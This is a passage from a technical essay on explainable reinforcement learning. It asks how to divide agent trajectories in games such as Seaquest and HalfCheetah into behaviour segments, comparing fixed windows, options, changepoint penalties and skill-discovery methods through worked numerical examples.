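Shorter recordings can be puzzling too. In the Seaquest example where the agent chooses LEFT, Deshmukh and colleagues print six frames from each of three attributed pieces, with the action the submarine took in each frame. Of these 18 actions, ten involve moving left, usually diagonally or while firing, but none is plain LEFT. Six involve moving right, and two are shots without movement. According to the caption, the submarine is lining up to face enemies from the left. That may well be right, but a reader without the caption could just as easily have noticed the submarine firing as it moved down and to the right.

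The ten participants in the grid-world study chose between trajectories. They weren't asked to point to the part of a trajectory that had convinced them, so the study doesn't show how well people guess.

### What windows cure

Cutting the recordings into windows of fixed length is the obvious remedy. With 30-step windows, the made-up episode looks like this:

| Steps | Contents | Average | Nearest pure behaviour |
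|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 30 patrol | (1, 0, 0) | patrol |
| 31–60 | 20 patrol, 10 fighting | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | patrol |
| 61–90 | 25 fighting, 5 surfacing | (0, 0.83, 0.17) | fighting |
| 91–100 | 10 surfacing | (0, 0, 1) | surfacing |

This is clearly better. The algorithm can now put ten of the surfacing steps in a surfacing cluster, and a viewer who sees the last piece will easily understand it. But two of the four pieces mix behaviours, and the trip to the surface is split between two pieces, with five steps in one and ten in the other.

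The clean piece at the end is also a matter of luck, because it exists only when the trajectory's length is not a multiple of 30. If the encoder needs at least 30 steps and we drop the remainder, only five steps of surfacing are left, in a window that counts as fighting. If we start cutting the same trajectory at step 11 instead, the last window runs from step 71 to step 100 and contains 15 steps of fighting and 15 of surfacing. Its average, (0, 0.5, 0.5), is equally far from both behaviours.

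A behaviour is certain to fill at least one window of length W only if it lasts at least 2W − 1 steps, since it may begin just after a window does. That means 59 steps for the 30-step windows in Seaquest and 49 for the 25-step windows in HalfCheetah. For a 15-step climb to the surface to be certain to fill a window, the windows would have to be eight steps or shorter. But windows that short bring back the ambiguity of single steps, so no single length suits both a 15-step climb and a 50-step patrol.

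This may help explain why filling the oxygen tank was the only Seaquest behaviour that the replicators could clearly match to a cluster. Filling the tank keeps the submarine at the surface for a while, whereas its destruction presumably takes only a few steps. The rest of the window shows whatever came before or after. Rishav and colleagues, who assign behaviours to steps instead of whole windows, do list a Seaquest cluster called "agent killed". However, Deshmukh and colleagues had also reported a cluster of bursting submarines with their 30-step windows, and the replicators could not clearly match their third behaviour, fighting at the surface, even though it is not obviously brief. Window length can therefore be only part of the explanation.

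Using windows only partly solves the deletion problem, because the method still deletes a whole cluster at a time, and deleting the mixed windows in it also removes other behaviours. Removing even a clearly labelled cluster can have broad effects. In HalfCheetah, removing the cluster labelled "forward stride" lowered the estimated value from 131.5 to 83.6, the largest drop among the ten clusters, and also changed the agent's torques the most. An agent that has lost its best examples of striding probably runs badly in general, and so acts differently in many states where striding is not the issue. The method attributed 16% of decisions to that cluster.

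Splitting a trajectory into windows can worsen the problem of giving a single answer. In the table above, the same trip to the surface is partly in a fighting window and partly in a surfacing window. If the agent learned to go up from both windows, the method can credit only one half of that behaviour. If either half would have been enough, removing one cluster at a time won't show that either mattered.

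### Is the objection fair?

In the published version of their paper, Rishav and colleagues criticise existing methods for attributing decisions to "coarse, episode-level summaries". This describes only the grid-world experiment among the three main experiments by Deshmukh and colleagues, since the other two used windows. Hu and colleagues make the same mistake when they cite Deshmukh and colleagues' method as a study of "entire" training trajectories.

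The objection is therefore accurate for the small maze, where it matters least because runs are short. I think a different version is correct for Seaquest, as the example above shows. The method cuts the recordings without regard to what the agent is doing, then gives each piece one embedding and one cluster. A piece that contains the end of a fight and the start of a climb will get a wrong or vague label.

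The method that Rishav and colleagues use can change the label from one step to the next within a sequence, so a long input needn't produce a blurred label. Their encoder also reads sequences of limited length, but at 60 steps in Seaquest and 50 in HalfCheetah, these are twice as long as the earlier windows, so the length of the pieces doesn't explain the difference.

Finer labels don't help when behaviours blend into each other. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that their segments are less distinct when behaviours overlap or change often, as in HalfCheetah. A simulated animal halfway between a stumble and a leap may have no single behaviour for an algorithm to find, wherever it divides the trajectory.

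### When the whole episode is the right answer

Cutting some recordings into parts gains little. The grid-world agent's estimated value at the start is 0.31, about what it would earn from an eight-move route (seven moves at −0.1 each, then +1 for the goal, ignoring the discount factor). Such a run has one purpose, and a viewer can understand it at a glance. Cutting also gains little when an episode is long but uniform. If the simulated animal only runs steadily for 1,000 steps, the average describes every part of the run fairly well.

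The question matters as well. Ge and colleagues recorded 300 runs at each of three ability levels for each of three simulated bodies, and their whole-trajectory embeddings formed separate clusters for the levels in every case. If we want to know whether an agent picked up a habit from skilled or clumsy runners, these are the right groups to compare. (They were also easy to separate, because one saved version of an agent had produced all the runs at a given level.)

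A stronger reply to the objection is that some decisions make sense only as part of a whole sequence. *Know your Trajectory* criticises an earlier method for summarising behaviour through separate states instead of analysing the full trajectory. Suppose the agent in Seaquest has five divers on board and half a tank of air, and it stays down to look for a sixth because with six it can surface without losing any. A segment of patrolling alone would show the submarine not refilling its air when it could, for no apparent reason, and a segment of surfacing alone would show only the end of the trip. A viewer has to see the rescues and the return to the surface together to understand why the agent stayed down.

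The walker experiment gives this reply some support, since the order of the skills mattered for reproducing a run's total reward. But total reward depends on the whole run, and many single decisions depend on much less. A viewer can understand why the agent surfaces with an empty tank without seeing the previous five minutes. Even when the sequence does matter, a viewer who sees all of it still has to work out that the rescues and the return to the surface belong together, and that the dozen sharks in between could have been left out.

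## What makes a stretch of an episode a good unit of explanation?

A useful piece of an episode has to be long enough to make sense and short enough to leave out irrelevant events. Researchers also want it to be continuous in time, so that someone can watch it as a clip. Similar pieces should recur in other episodes, so that a decision can be attributed to a group of recordings. Each kind of piece should be distinct from the others, and people should be able to name it and mostly agree on the name. Finally, the piece should be related to the policy's choices.

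A good unit should pick out a difference in how the agent acts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose we cut the Seaquest recordings wherever the submarine crosses the middle of the screen, and the agent fights and surfaces in the same way on both sides. This division doesn't explain any of the agent's decisions, even though the pieces are continuous, recur in every game, and are easy to tell apart and name as "left half" and "right half".

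### Where the requirements conflict

Short pieces are more likely to recur. Any long game contains plenty of single UP steps, but no two games contain the same five minutes of rescues and sharks. But longer pieces are easier to name, because single steps are often ambiguous.

Continuity and distinctness conflict whenever something interrupts a behaviour. If the submarine spends three steps dodging a shark on its way up, we can keep the climb as one segment that includes some dodging, or make the dodge its own segment and split the climb in two. Rishav and colleagues label each step, which favours distinctness.

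An algorithm can also find differences that people can't name. In a maze with lava and two goals, Rishav and colleagues found 12 clusters and write that each represents a unique behaviour. But five of the labels are variations on exploration, two are the same ("transition stage"), and the researchers admit that it is hard to see what another cluster signifies. They attribute the many exploration clusters to the data, which came from partly trained agents that still explored a lot.

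A good name can also describe something the policy never chose. Everyone would recognise the Seaquest cluster "agent killed", but the agent didn't decide to be killed. The decisions that led to its death came earlier, in a stretch that is probably harder to name.

We can at least measure whether people agree on the boundaries. Psychologists show viewers a film and ask them to press a button whenever one meaningful activity ends and another begins. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes scoring the results by dividing the film into one-second bins, finding the share of viewers who marked a boundary in each bin, and correlating each viewer's boundaries with those shares. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that a separate group of people rated boundaries as stronger when more viewers had agreed on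 them.

The same test would work on recorded games. I expect good agreement about surfacing and much less about HalfCheetah, because viewers can guess why a submarine surfaces but have little idea what a particular torque is for.

### Three definitions of a behaviour

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a course of action that can last for many steps. They had earlier used "behaviors", among other words, for similar things, and they chose the new term *option* to avoid confusion. An option has three parts:

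$$o = \langle I,\ \pi_o,\ b \rangle$$

I is the set of states in which the agent can start the option, π_o is the option's internal policy, and b(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s. (Sutton and colleagues write β for b.) Once the option stops, the agent picks another. An option for surfacing might start in any state where the tank is less than a quarter full, take the submarine to the surface and hold it there, and stop when the tank is full.

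A unit with a starting set and a stopping rule explains more than a clip does. The starting set shows when the agent surfaces, and the stopping rule gives a good idea of why. If the submarine dives again as soon as the shark has gone, it probably surfaced to dodge the shark.

A recording shows where one climb began and ended, but we have to infer the other states in which the agent would have begun or ended one. An ordinary agent chooses single actions, so any options we find in its play are our description of its behaviour, not parts of its policy.

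The definition also allows an option of any length. A single action is an option with b = 1 everywhere. Two options in a row make a new option, so a whole game could be joined into one. Sutton and colleagues also allow options that stop after a set time, so following the agent's own policy for exactly 30 steps is an option. Nearly two decades later, *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) still called the definition of a good set of options an open problem.

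The team that tried to reproduce the results of Deshmukh and colleagues defined a high-level behaviour in terms closer to the recordings, as a pattern within a trajectory that leads to the same result and repeats over multiple trajectories. Unlike the definition of an option, this one requires recurrence. The team also used it to test whether a cluster showed a given behaviour. For "falling into lava" in the grid-world, they looked for a reward of −1 near the end of each trajectory, and they counted a cluster as showing that behaviour if more than 90% of its trajectories had one.

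Results can be a poor guide to decisions, though. A submarine that runs out of air and one that hits a shark both explode, but the agents made different mistakes. Conversely, two identical climbs have different results if one submarine carries six divers and the other carries five, because the second loses a diver.

In *BXRL* (behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) do not use segments. They wanted a way to ask why an agent has a certain habit. One of their examples is a music service that answers 10% of requests with *The Final Countdown*. Each choice of the song is unremarkable, so explaining a single choice would miss the problem.

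They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions, in which being a smoker means being likely to fill and light a pipe under certain conditions. From this they derive four properties. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, it recurs in multiple episodes, it comes in degrees, and it is limited to certain states or certain aspects of the action. Their formal definition is much shorter. A *behaviour measure* is any function from a policy to a number,

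$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where Π is the set of policies and a larger m(π) means that the policy π exhibits the behaviour more strongly. For surfacing, we could use

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{low}}}\left[\pi(\text{UP} \mid s)\right]$$

which is the average probability of UP over a fixed collection of screens, 𝒟_low, in which the tank is nearly empty. An agent that always goes up would also score highly, so a contrast is often better. Rachum and colleagues suggest subtracting the probability of the same action in a different situation, in our case π(UP | full tank). The difference shows how much more likely the agent is to go up when the tank is low, which is close to what we mean by relevance to the policy's choices.

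"Any function" covers more than the four properties. A policy's expected total reward is also a function from policies to numbers, and so is its probability of choosing UP on one screen, although that is only a single decision.

To demonstrate the idea, Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator and trained an agent on a four-lane highway. They hand-picked six situations in which the agent steered left, steered right or accelerated and then crashed within two steps. They measured collision behaviour as the average probability of those actions in those situations, and plotted it over training. By 4 million steps the agent had learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate had risen from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster, which earned more reward but caused more collisions.

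The researchers explain this change themselves, by comparing the rewards for speed and safety. They show that someone can define a behaviour and track it, but they do not build a method that explains a behaviour measure. They do describe how to adapt three existing methods. For example, the gradient method of Hu and colleagues could identify the training records that raised m(π) instead of those that raised the probability of one action.

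Behaviour measures have no beginning or end, so they avoid the problem of boundaries except when a behaviour takes several different actions. To overtake, for example, a car moves left, speeds up and moves back to the right. A measure of overtaking has to combine all three actions. If it is based on moving left 20 metres behind the next car, it may give a misleadingly low score to a driver who waits until 10 metres. Rachum and colleagues suggest building such behaviours out of options, which again raises the question of how long an option should be.

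### Putting a price on boundaries

Statisticians have a standard way to pose this question. They often want to find the points at which a series of measurements changes character. Every extra cut makes the segments more uniform, so without some restraint they would end up cutting everywhere. The usual remedy is to charge a fixed price β for each segment. In the version that Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, use, the best segmentation is the one that minimises

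$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,C(\text{segment}_k) + \beta\,\right] = \text{total misfit} + \beta K$$

where K is the number of segments and C is the misfit within a segment. (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, charge for each cut instead. This lowers every total by β, so the same segmentation wins.)

We can try this on the made-up episode with 50 steps of patrol, 35 of fighting and 15 of surfacing. We define a segment's misfit as the number of steps that don't belong to its most common behaviour. If the whole episode is one segment, its most common behaviour is patrol and the other 50 steps don't fit, so the total is 50 + β. With two segments, the best cut comes after the patrol. The 15 surfacing steps then don't fit in the segment with the fighting, so the total is 15 + 2β. With three segments, every step fits and the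 total is 3β. A fourth segment would only add another β.

| β | One segment (50 + β) | Two segments (15 + 2β) | Three segments (3β) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 25 | 15 | three |
| 20 | 70 | 55 | 60 | two |
| 40 | 90 | 95 | 120 | one |

Three segments are best when β is below 15, two when it is between 15 and 35, and one when it is above 35, because a boundary is justified only if it removes more than β steps of misfit. At β = 20, the trip to the surface becomes part of the fight segment, so the segmentation doesn't help a viewer who wants to know why the submarine surfaced.

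An interruption in the middle of a behaviour has to last longer to count, because separating it takes two boundaries. It needs more than 2β steps. If the climb contains a three-step dodge, the dodge becomes a segment of its own only when β is below 1.5. With β between 1.5 and 12, the climb stays in one piece, dodge included, which is probably what a viewer would want. (The upper limit is 12 because only 12 of the 15 steps now count as surfacing.)

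Killick and colleagues list some standard values for β, such as 2p and p log n, where p is the number of parameters that each cut adds to the model and n is the number of data points. Haynes and colleagues warn that these values depend on assumptions about the data that may be false, and that choosing β is "not usually straightforward". Such values are meant to prevent overfitting, where an algorithm detects changes that are only noise. All the changes in the made-up episode are real, but we still have to decide how many to show.

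We can't choose β by minimising the total either, because the total is always lowest when β is zero. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, show that the same thing happens when an agent learns its own options and is penalised for ending one. If the algorithm may adjust the penalty to maximise reward, the penalty falls to zero.

Without a penalty for switching, such agents often change options at almost every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the best policy doesn't need options, because single actions can do everything. It also describes the opposite failure, in which the agent uses one option for the whole task. So neither reward nor the recordings determine the right length.

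Ammoura and colleagues replace the fixed penalty for stopping an option with one that depends on the situation. The penalty is the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. In a task where the goal moves partway through training, their agents succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty. A similar rule for dividing recordings would lower the penalty for a boundary where the agent had little reason to carry on, and so tie boundaries to the policy's choices. But the experiment tested how well agents adapt, and boundaries that help with that might not help a person understand the agent's behaviour.

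The result also depends on the labels we start with. Suppose the submarine patrols left for 25 steps and then right for 25, and we count these as two behaviours, as Rishav and colleagues do in Seaquest. At β = 20, the best segmentation now has three pieces. It splits the patrol where the submarine turns but still groups the climb for air with the fight.

The formula also doesn't account for recurrence, because it applies to one episode at a time. Methods based on compression do. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) looks for the skills that give the shortest description of all the trajectories. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026), a run compresses well if it breaks down into a few long phrases from a shared dictionary. By this standard, a 15-step climb that occurs in hundreds of games is worth separating, but a lucky escape of the same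 length may not be. However, someone still has to choose how much weight the 2024 method gives to compression.

Rishav and colleagues say they tuned their clustering so that people could interpret the clusters, and that other settings might also have produced clusters containing some form of behaviour.

### Letting the question decide

If we can't determine the right scale from the data, perhaps we can from what the person asking wants to know. Rachum and colleagues point out that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Oxygen is a bad explanation of why a barn burned down, because the barns that didn't burn had oxygen too.

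The right unit for a submarine also depends on the question. To explain why it went up instead of firing, we need the 15-step climb, and β has to be below 15. To explain why this agent outlives another, we may need the whole cycle of patrolling, fighting and surfacing, and a β above 35 would work.

People easily adjust the scale in this way. In *IBES*, a study of how to write instructions, participants divided a notebook activity into an average of 4.6 segments when asked for coarse ones and 12.0 when asked for fine ones. For a pump activity, the averages were 6.1 and 18.1.

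Relying on the question to set the scale has two problems. First, with a method like that of Deshmukh and colleagues, changing β to suit a question would mean new segments, new clusters and another round of retraining. Second, people don't always know what timescale the answer is on. Someone who asks why a submarine with five divers on board doesn't surface for air may expect to hear about the last few seconds, even if the reason lies in the last few minutes.

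It may therefore be better to divide an episode at several levels, with short segments nested inside longer ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) proposes a conversation that begins with the most general explanation and becomes more specific until the person is satisfied. Nested segments would suit the way people see events. *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing* describes earlier findings that coarse events consist of several finer ones, and that viewers can mark either kind in the same activity.

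The made-up episode nests because the cut after the patrol stays in place when we lower β and add another cut. Nesting isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose a submarine patrols for 40 steps, fights for 28 and surfaces for 40, except that steps 49 and 50 look like patrolling and steps 59 and 60 look like surfacing. At β = 10 the best cuts are after steps 40 and 68, where the behaviour changes. At β = 30 only one cut is worth the penalty, and the best place for it is between steps 50 and 58, in the middle of the fight. Moving from the coarse level to the fine one therefore removes that boundary and adds two others.

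We can make the levels nest by only splitting existing segments, but we may then miss the segmentation with the lowest total, as Killick and colleagues note of one such method.

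## Which methods cut an episode into behaviours?

Fixed windows divide an episode at regular time intervals. Other methods place a boundary where something in the recording changes, and what counts as a change varies by method.

| Signal | A new segment begins when | Someone has to supply | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | the agent has just reached a notable event | a list of events | explanation |
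| Regions of the state space | the agent enters a region where it acts, moves or scores differently | meaningful measurements of the state | explanation |
| Prediction by skills | a different skill predicts the actions better | usually the number of skills or segments | control |
| Compression | switching skills shortens the description of the recordings | how accurate the predictions must remain | control |

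"Control" here means cutting up recordings to obtain ready-made skills for a new agent. Researchers judge such a method mainly by how quickly the new agent learns, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone can name the skills.

### Working backwards from milestones

If we already know which events matter in a game, we can label every step by the next such event. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) does this, and assumes that everything an agent does before one of these events is its strategy for reaching it.

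An expert writes a test for each milestone, which compares the states before and after a step and returns yes or no. The algorithm runs all the tests on every step and notes the times t\*₁, t\*₂ and so on at which the agent reached a milestone. Each step then takes its label from the milestone ahead of it:

$$y_t = \text{label of the milestone reached at } t^*_n \quad \text{for } t^*_{n-1} \le t < t^*_n$$

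Finally, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) learns to predict the label from the state. The tree is the explanation because it gives the conditions under which the agent pursues each milestone.

Acharya and colleagues tested this in an 8 by 8 grid, where an agent collects up to three fuel pods and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it. The milestones were reaching a pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. For pods, the labels also record whether the agent is going for the pod closest to itself, closest to the goal or furthest from the adversary. These relations can change as the agent and adversary move, so a label can change before the agent reaches the pod. There were seven labels in total. One of the learned rules, which is sensible and easy to read, is that the agent goes straight to the goal if the goal is nearer than any pod.

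The tree predicted the correct label for 78% of the steps in the test data, but its balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, was only 44%. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the uneven mix of labels, which kept the tree from finding the conditions for the rarer strategies. This matters because people often want a rare strategy explained. They also trained a tree on games generated by a learned model of the environment, which saves the agent from having to play. On the same test data, this tree reached 76% accuracy and 38% balanced accuracy.

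These figures measure only how well the tree predicts the labels, which may themselves be wrong. In the made-up episode with 50 steps of patrol, 35 of fighting and 15 of surfacing, suppose the milestones are destroying an enemy and refilling the tank, and the submarine hits its last enemy at step 80. Every step before that gets the label "destroy an enemy", including the entire patrol, because patrolling has no milestone. The last five steps of the fight, in which the submarine fires and misses, get the label "refill the tank".

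Changes of plan cause a similar problem. If a submarine chases a diver for 40 steps, then runs low on air and gives up, those 40 steps will also be labelled as surfacing.

### Regions where the agent acts alike

*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) divides the state space into regions whose states are similar in what the agent does there, how much reward it goes on to collect, and how the state changes from one step to the next. It doesn't need a list of events to do this. An episode becomes a path through these regions, and we can treat each unbroken stay in a region as a segment.

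The method starts with all the recorded steps in one region and looks for the best place to split it. A split is a threshold on one feature of the state, such as "less than a quarter of a tank". To measure how mixed the actions in a region are, the method uses the Gini impurity,

$$I = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

where p_a is the share of the steps in which the agent takes action a. Suppose that a region holds 100 steps, 50 UP and 50 FIRE, so its impurity is 0.5. We split it by the level of the tank. On the low side the agent goes up in 45 of 50 steps, and on the high side it fires in 45 of 50. Each side has an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the split has reduced the impurity by 0.32. Splitting the region at the middle of the screen instead, with the same mixture of actions on both sides, would reduce it by nothing. TripleTree would therefore reject that particular useless boundary, unless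 the rewards or movements differed between the two sides.

For rewards and movements, the method uses the variance instead of the Gini impurity. It then combines the three reductions into one score for the split:

$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D}$$

Q_A, Q_V and Q_D are the reductions in impurity for action, value (later reward) and change of state. Dividing each by its impurity before any splitting (I_A, I_V or I_D) puts all three on the same scale. The user chooses the weights θ. Splitting continues until the tree reaches a maximum number of regions. The method also uses the order of the steps to calculate how often the agent moves from one region to another and how long it stays in each.

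Bewley and Lawry applied this to LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down in a landing zone. They recorded 100,000 steps by a high-scoring agent. Although the task is symmetric, the agent landed better from the left, which could not be seen from its score. Its approaches from the right were wider and occasionally missed the zone, after which the lander had to shuffle along the ground.

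However, the method produces many pieces when used to cut episodes. The chosen tree for LunarLander had 450 regions, compared with the eight or ten clusters that other researchers found in Seaquest. Some of the boundaries may also have little to do with behaviour. In a simple driving task, Bewley and Lawry found areas where the value varied a lot while the agent's action and movement did not. The same could happen when a submarine is on a steady patrol. The value falls as the air runs out, so the tree might cut the patrol at several air levels. Setting the weight θ_V to zero would prevent those cuts.

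The features also have to be meaningful to people. LunarLander's observations are eight numbers, including height, speed and tilt, but Seaquest's are images, and a threshold on the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. Someone would first have to extract the submarine's depth, its air supply and the positions of its enemies. Even then, the explanation would describe a readable model that only approximates the policy, a limitation that Milani and colleagues point out in methods that replace a network with such a model.

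### Segments that one skill can predict

Methods built for control usually don't need milestones or readable features. They extend behaviour cloning by giving the imitator a code z as well as the state. The code represents the current skill and must stay fixed within a segment. If the code for fighting predicts the submarine's actions well up to step 85 and badly after that, a boundary there improves the predictions.

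Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, train a network to find such boundaries in recordings of states and actions, without rewards or labels. The network predicts where the first segment ends, gives that segment a code, masks it out and repeats the process on the rest. For a given set of boundaries b and codes z, the probability of the recorded actions is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{M}\ \prod_{t\,\in\,\text{segment } i} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_i)$$

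where M is the number of segments. The boundaries are soft during training, which means that a step can belong partly to one segment and partly to the next, so training can shift them gradually. Kipf and colleagues report that CompILE found correct task boundaries in a grid game and in a continuous-control task. An agent that used the resulting skills could learn from sparse rewards, where agents without them struggled.

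The user has to set the maximum number of segments and their typical length, λ, in advance. Without a preference about length, CompILE can produce single-step segments or put the whole recording in one segment. Kipf and colleagues therefore use a Poisson distribution to favour lengths close to λ. With λ = 33, a 33-step segment is more than 300 times as likely as a 15-step one before the recording is taken into account.

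Good predictions can outweigh the preference for longer segments, which works against giving the trip to the surface its own code. If a separate code triples the probability of each of the climb's 15 actions, the recording becomes 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, times as likely. For a three-step dodge, the same tripling would gain a factor of only 27, while that preference works against it by a factor of about 2.5 billion.

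The number of skills is another setting that is hard to choose, because nobody knows how many a complex game contains. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, infer it from the recordings. Their skills are options, each with a policy and a stopping rule. They assume infinitely many options and assign their probabilities by stick-breaking: the first option gets a random fraction of the total probability, the next gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on, so most options get almost none.

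No computer can train infinitely many networks, so the method starts with a few options and adds more. At regular intervals it calculates U(h), the share of the recorded steps whose action option h predicts best. It adds an option unless some existing option satisfies

$$U(h) < \frac{\delta}{K}$$

where K is the current number of options and δ is a constant below 1. In other words, it stops adding options once it has one that is hardly used.

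Villecroze and colleagues first tested the rule on a task where the number of options needed is known. An agent sees a message once and has to repeat it four steps later, so it needs one option for each possible message. The method found enough options, and at most one more than needed. They then used the method to discover options from recordings of expert Atari play and gave those options to a new agent. In every game except Asterix and Space Invaders, the new agent did as well as it did with the best hand-picked number of options.

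This rule can't distinguish an option that covers a rare behaviour from a spare one. For example, if δ is 0.5 and there are five options, the threshold is 10%. If one option covers dodging, which takes up 3% of the steps, the method stops there, even if two of the more common behaviours still share an option.

### Charging for every switch

A set of skills can predict the recorded actions perfectly and still be useless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out that a separate skill for each whole trajectory would reproduce the data, and so would a new skill at every step. They conclude that prediction alone doesn't determine where the boundaries between skills should go.

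Their method, LOVE, therefore also minimises the number of bits needed to write down which skills occur in a recording. On average this is

$$\text{cost} = n_s \times H(z), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

where n_s is the average number of segments in a trajectory and p(z) is the share of segments that use skill z. The entropy H(z) is low when a few skills account for most segments. LOVE minimises the cost on condition that the predictions stay good enough.

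Suppose we have 717 recordings like the made-up episode, each with one patrol, one fight and one trip to the surface. The table below gives the cost per recording of several ways to divide them.

| Division | Segments | Entropy (bits) | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| patrol, fight, surfacing | 3 | 1.58 | 4.8 |
| each behaviour cut in half | 6 | 1.58 | 9.5 |
| a different skill for each recording | 1 | 9.49 | 9.5 |
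| a new skill every step, from 8 equally common ones | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The natural division is the cheapest of these.

Jiang and colleagues' main experiment used 2,000 demonstrations from a 10 by 10 grid, in which the demonstrator picked up three objects in a given order. The correct boundaries fell between one pickup and the next trip. In the following table, recall is the share of the correct boundaries that a method found, precision is the share of its boundaries that were correct, and F1 combines the two. DDO and VTA are older methods that rely on prediction alone.

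| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DDO | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| VTA | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| DDO with a minimum skill length | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| VTA with a minimum skill length | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

DDO and VTA put a boundary at nearly every step, so they found all the correct boundaries but also many incorrect ones. Forcing them to use longer skills reduced the number of boundaries but didn't put the remaining ones in the right places. All the methods had learned to reproduce the demonstrations, so good predictions are weak evidence that the boundaries are right.

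Success in control is also weak evidence of good boundaries. With the minimum length, DDO's skills moved towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places. Yet they helped a new agent learn three-object tasks about as well as LOVE's skills did, though LOVE did much better when the new tasks had five objects. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation (2020)*, which turns human demonstrations into options, reports that its options helped an agent learn in a maze of four rooms. This is a good reason to use such options, but it doesn't show that they would make good explanations.

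### When a single skill explains everything

The table of costs leaves out the lowest-cost division, which would use one skill for every recording. If that skill could predict every action, there would be one segment per recording and no entropy, so the cost would be zero.

The trained submarine agent's own policy, treated as one skill, predicts its actions while patrolling, fighting and surfacing as well as anything can, because the state already shows how much air is left. A sufficiently powerful version of LOVE should therefore find no boundaries in recordings of a single agent that reacts only to the current state.

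This didn't happen in the grid experiment because the demonstrator was following a list of objects that Jiang and colleagues removed from the recordings. The same state could then call for different actions depending on which object came next, and the skills had to supply the missing information. Villecroze and colleagues' message task works the same way, since the message disappears after the first step. These methods find boundaries where a hidden intention changes, which is what we want from recordings of people, but an agent without memory has no hidden intentions.

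In practice, networks are limited, so several skills may predict complicated play better than one. Villecroze and colleagues obtained useful options from recordings of a trained Atari agent. But in early experiments their method sometimes settled on too few options, so they added a term that rewards using all of them equally. Removing the term made results much worse in the message task but mattered less in the Atari games, so the term can't fully explain the options found there. Still, its use means that the number of skills is partly the researchers' choice.

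Explanation and control also differ in how they should treat unhelpful behaviours. Jiang and colleagues name general offline datasets as an open challenge, because LOVE might learn noisy or unhelpful behaviours from them. Someone building a new agent wants to leave those behaviours out, but they need to be included when the goal is to explain why an agent keeps crashing.

Later methods still use compression. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* starts from short initial segments and merges them into longer, reusable ones, with an upper limit on the number of skills. In 2025, Ge and colleagues built embeddings of whole trajectories, modelling the skill-finding stage on LOVE and using both its skills and its boundaries. They aimed to represent trajectories, not to explain single decisions. Rishav and colleagues, whose method was built for explanation, obtain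 their segments from a learned codebook and a graph.

### Picking moments and ranking recordings

Some explanations don't need boundaries between behaviours. HIGHLIGHTS, for instance, shows clips from around the states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap in value between the best and worst action. According to Milani and colleagues, it also selects for diversity, so a summary shouldn't be filled with nearly identical clips. The clips don't show where a behaviour began or ended.

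The gap can also be misleading. Suppose UP is worth 60, LEFT is worth 59, and DOWN, which leads straight into a shark, is worth 5. The gap of 55 makes the state look critical, although any sensible agent is choosing between two almost equally good actions.

*Know your Trajectory* raises a similar objection, that the gap doesn't measure how decisively the agent prefers its chosen action. The paper tries several corrections and settles on multiplying the gap by closeness to the goal. It then averages the result over a trajectory τ:

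$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{s \in \tau}\left[\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\right] \times \left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

V(s) is the value of the state and s_final is the goal state. This correction doesn't address the objection, because closeness to the goal is the same whether the agent is decisive or not. One of the other corrections tried was based on decisiveness, but it did worse.

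The chosen formula finds good play. In LunarLander, the five top-ranked trajectories earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the gap alone produced an average reward of 117, and all five trajectories ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm upwards, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps compared with 70.

To explain the best trajectory, the method takes each step in turn, replaces the recorded action with a different one, and lets the agent continue from there. In both tasks, every alternative trajectory turned out worse than the original. This is a good answer to someone who asks whether the agent should have acted differently. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the method had already picked the trajectory with the best outcome from the top of the ranking.

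Averaging importance over a whole trajectory can hide a short, important behaviour. If the 15 surfacing steps of the made-up episode each have an importance of 55 and the other 85 steps have an importance of 5, the average is 12.5. An uneventful recording with an importance of 13 at every step would rank higher. *Know your Trajectory* suggests future work on finding the few critical states within a trajectory, which would make its method more like HIGHLIGHTS.

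### Grouping recordings by who played them

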